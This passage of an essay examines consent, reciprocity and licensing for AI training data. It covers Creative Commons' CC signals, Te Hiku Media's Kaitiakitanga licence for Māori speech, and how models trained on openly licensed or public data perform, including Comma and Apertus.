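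Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose licences let people share their work freely, has moved towards this view. In its *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026), a lawyer who spent years in the open-licensing movement says, "We had been undervaluing the role of boundaries around reuse." She calls the present arrangement a free-for-all, and Creative Commons warns that people are losing the instinct to share as a result.

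In June 2025 the organisation proposed "CC signals", machine-readable conditions that the keeper of a collection could attach to it. There were four in the first draft:

- **Credit.** The developer names the source.
- **Direct contribution.** The developer also gives money or other support to whoever maintains the collection.
- **Ecosystem contribution.** The support goes to the wider commons instead.
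- **Open.** The developer makes the resulting model open.

The keeper of a collection chooses the condition, and the developer meets it by giving something back, which is close to the reciprocity Leanne Simpson described. But a signal can't force a developer to comply, any more than robots.txt can. It also can't produce credit on every output, because a generated image usually can't be traced to particular training images. Listing the collections a developer used is more realistic. The idea has at least spread to Really Simple Licensing, a rival standard for publishers, which in December 2025 adopted a contribution option that Creative Commons had helped to design.

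Rules work better when an institution can back them with a service. In 2022 Google became one of the first customers for the Wikimedia Foundation's paid feed of articles, and in January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity had joined. The service brought in about $3.4 million in 2023–24, under 2% of the foundation's income. The money helps run the site and doesn't go to the editors.

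This is a payment for convenience, and a company that won't pay can still use the articles. It helps most with the cost of crawlers, since a customer with a direct feed has less reason to overload the servers. Few collections could copy this arrangement. A village archive with 4,000 photographs has nothing that Google needs every minute. Creative Commons says there is a lack of "durable intermediaries" to look after shared resources. An organisation that negotiated for a thousand small archives would have a better chance of being heard.

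### Māori speech and the right to decide

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their people, lands and culture. It goes further than a request for payment, because a people that governs its data can also refuse to share it.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance summed up the claim in 2019 as the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all the FAIR principles even if the people it describes have no say over it and gain nothing from it.

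Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes, put these ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases aloud. In ten days around 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes the language. By 2024 the software was 92% accurate, according to Nvidia, whose processors it ran on.

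Lionbridge, one of the companies that wanted recordings like these, offered to pay people by the hour to record themselves speaking Māori. Te Hiku's leaders objected that technology companies would sell the language back to families whose grandparents had been beaten at school for speaking it. They also declined to release their own data under an ordinary open licence, because large companies have the computers and engineers to exploit open data and most Māori do not.

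Instead, Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship. The licence makes Te Hiku the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Te Hiku decides who may use them, and the benefits must flow back to the people they came from. This arrangement puts each CARE principle into practice. The transcription tool serves Māori speakers (collective benefit), the tribes decide through a body they own (authority to control), Te Hiku answers to the people who recorded themselves (responsibility), and it rules out uses such as surveillance (ethics).

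The licence binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku. When OpenAI released its speech recogniser, Whisper, in 2022, it reported training the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours that it classed as Māori. If that label is right, OpenAI had over four times as much Māori speech as the campaign had collected, without asking any of the tribes. In its response, Te Hiku called Whisper a case study in colonisation. Without a law behind it, a community's licence can protect a new dataset but not speech already posted on YouTube.

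African researchers have tried to preserve more openness. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria helped to create, has two sets of terms. Users in Africa and other developing countries can use a dataset much as they would under an ordinary open licence, while users in richer countries must give the community money or another benefit in return. Chijioke Okorie, from the lab, was among the scholars whose discussions led Creative Commons to talk of "the limits of license-centric thinking".

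Supporters of open data object that such licences reduce what everyone can use. A developer can't freely mix the data with Wikipedia, and it isn't obvious which terms apply to a Kenyan start-up with American investors. These problems affect researchers as well as companies. But an ordinary open licence gives the greatest advantage to whoever has the most computing power. And if speakers would otherwise keep their recordings to themselves, a licence with conditions increases what others can use.

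It is also hard to say who speaks for a community. Five tribes in the north can't speak for every Māori, and elders and young speakers may want different things. Te Hiku's authority is easiest to defend over recordings that people gave it for a stated purpose. Royalty societies and governments face the same question and have a harder time answering it, because most of the people whose pictures are in LAION-5B never joined a group that could represent them.

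### When copyright has expired

In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes made some of the earliest field recordings, of Passamaquoddy people in Maine singing and telling stories. Any rights in the wax cylinders went to Fewkes and the institutions that kept them, not to the people he recorded. More than a century later, the Passamaquoddy worked with the Library of Congress to add the tribe's own labels to the recordings, including one that translates as "This is not sold."

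A developer who checks only copyright would miss other reasons to restrict a work. Copyright lasts for a limited time, so it can expire while those reasons remain. Some songs are meant only for a particular ceremony or season, and some stories have no known author and never had copyright. The people in colonial photographs also keep their claims after the photographs enter the public domain, because the expiry of copyright ends only the photographer's claim.

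A sensible test for material left by the dead would be whether a living community has a connection to it and objects to its use in training. This is a narrower question than whether anyone may see the material. Consent from the dead shouldn't be required for everything, because historians need to read old letters and look at old photographs.

Collecting more data from neglected communities also doesn't help if they still have no control over it, which Bot Populi describes as "extractive inclusion". In India's plan, for example, the committee argued against opt-outs partly because they would make datasets less representative. This makes the under-representation of small languages a reason to deny their speakers the right to refuse. Fairer terms would let these communities decide what to record, who may hold copies and when to stop.

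### How well models do with permission

The best evidence on openly licensed text comes from Comma, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the Common Pile. Its developers left out works whose licences forbid commercial use or changes, and tried to avoid works that someone had uploaded under an open licence without holding the rights.

Comma matched Meta's first Llama of the same size overall when each had trained on a trillion tokens, but their strengths differed. Comma scored about 42% on the exam-style MMLU test, against Llama's 35%, and was much better at writing code. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, Comma scored about 63% and Llama 76%. The Common Pile is rich in research papers, government documents and code, but it has much less of what people write about their hobbies and daily lives, because few of them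 attach a licence to it. Comma is therefore weakest on everyday subjects, for which models depend most on the writing of people who were neither asked nor paid.

Developers of newer commercial models have also used far more text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 beat Comma easily. Comma's developers had to repeat some sources many times to reach even one or two trillion. Common Corpus, another permissive collection, includes text in many languages but has only about two trillion tokens. Nobody has yet shown that such sources could support a model close to the current leaders.

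The gap looked smaller for pictures. In 2023 researchers trained an image generator, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million Creative Commons photographs, and people rated its output about as highly as that of Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the photographs had no useful captions, so the researchers generated them with BLIP-2, a model trained partly on LAION's captioned pictures. Unlike the photographers, the people whose captions trained BLIP-2 had not licensed their work.

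### Public models

Governments could also own the models. Switzerland has gone furthest with Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers published the weights, code and training recipe. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, and removed pages from sites that had opted out, even if the pages were crawled before the opt-out. The larger version averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, almost the same as Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

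Apertus's result is much stronger than Comma's, but its developers relied on a weaker standard of permission. They used pages whose owners had not objected, and most of those owners have never heard of Apertus. Public ownership addresses the complaint that companies enclose common knowledge, but not the complaints about consent and lost commissions.

The usual objection to public models is cost. No public laboratory could match the money Anthropic raised in its IPO, so a public model will probably trail the leading commercial ones. It can still be good enough to search an archive or translate a letter, and companies may offer nothing better for languages with few speakers. People without the hardware to run Apertus can use it in a web browser through the nonprofit Public AI.

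Another worry is political control, since a government that pays for a model may want a say in how the model's answers portray the government. Public broadcasters have the same problem and use independent boards to deal with it, with mixed success. Publishing the training data and weights also helps, because outsiders can look for interference.

The Netherlands has combined public funding with payment to publishers. Its government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. In 2025 the country's news publishers, who were free to refuse, agreed as a group to supply their archives in return for a share of any income from the model.
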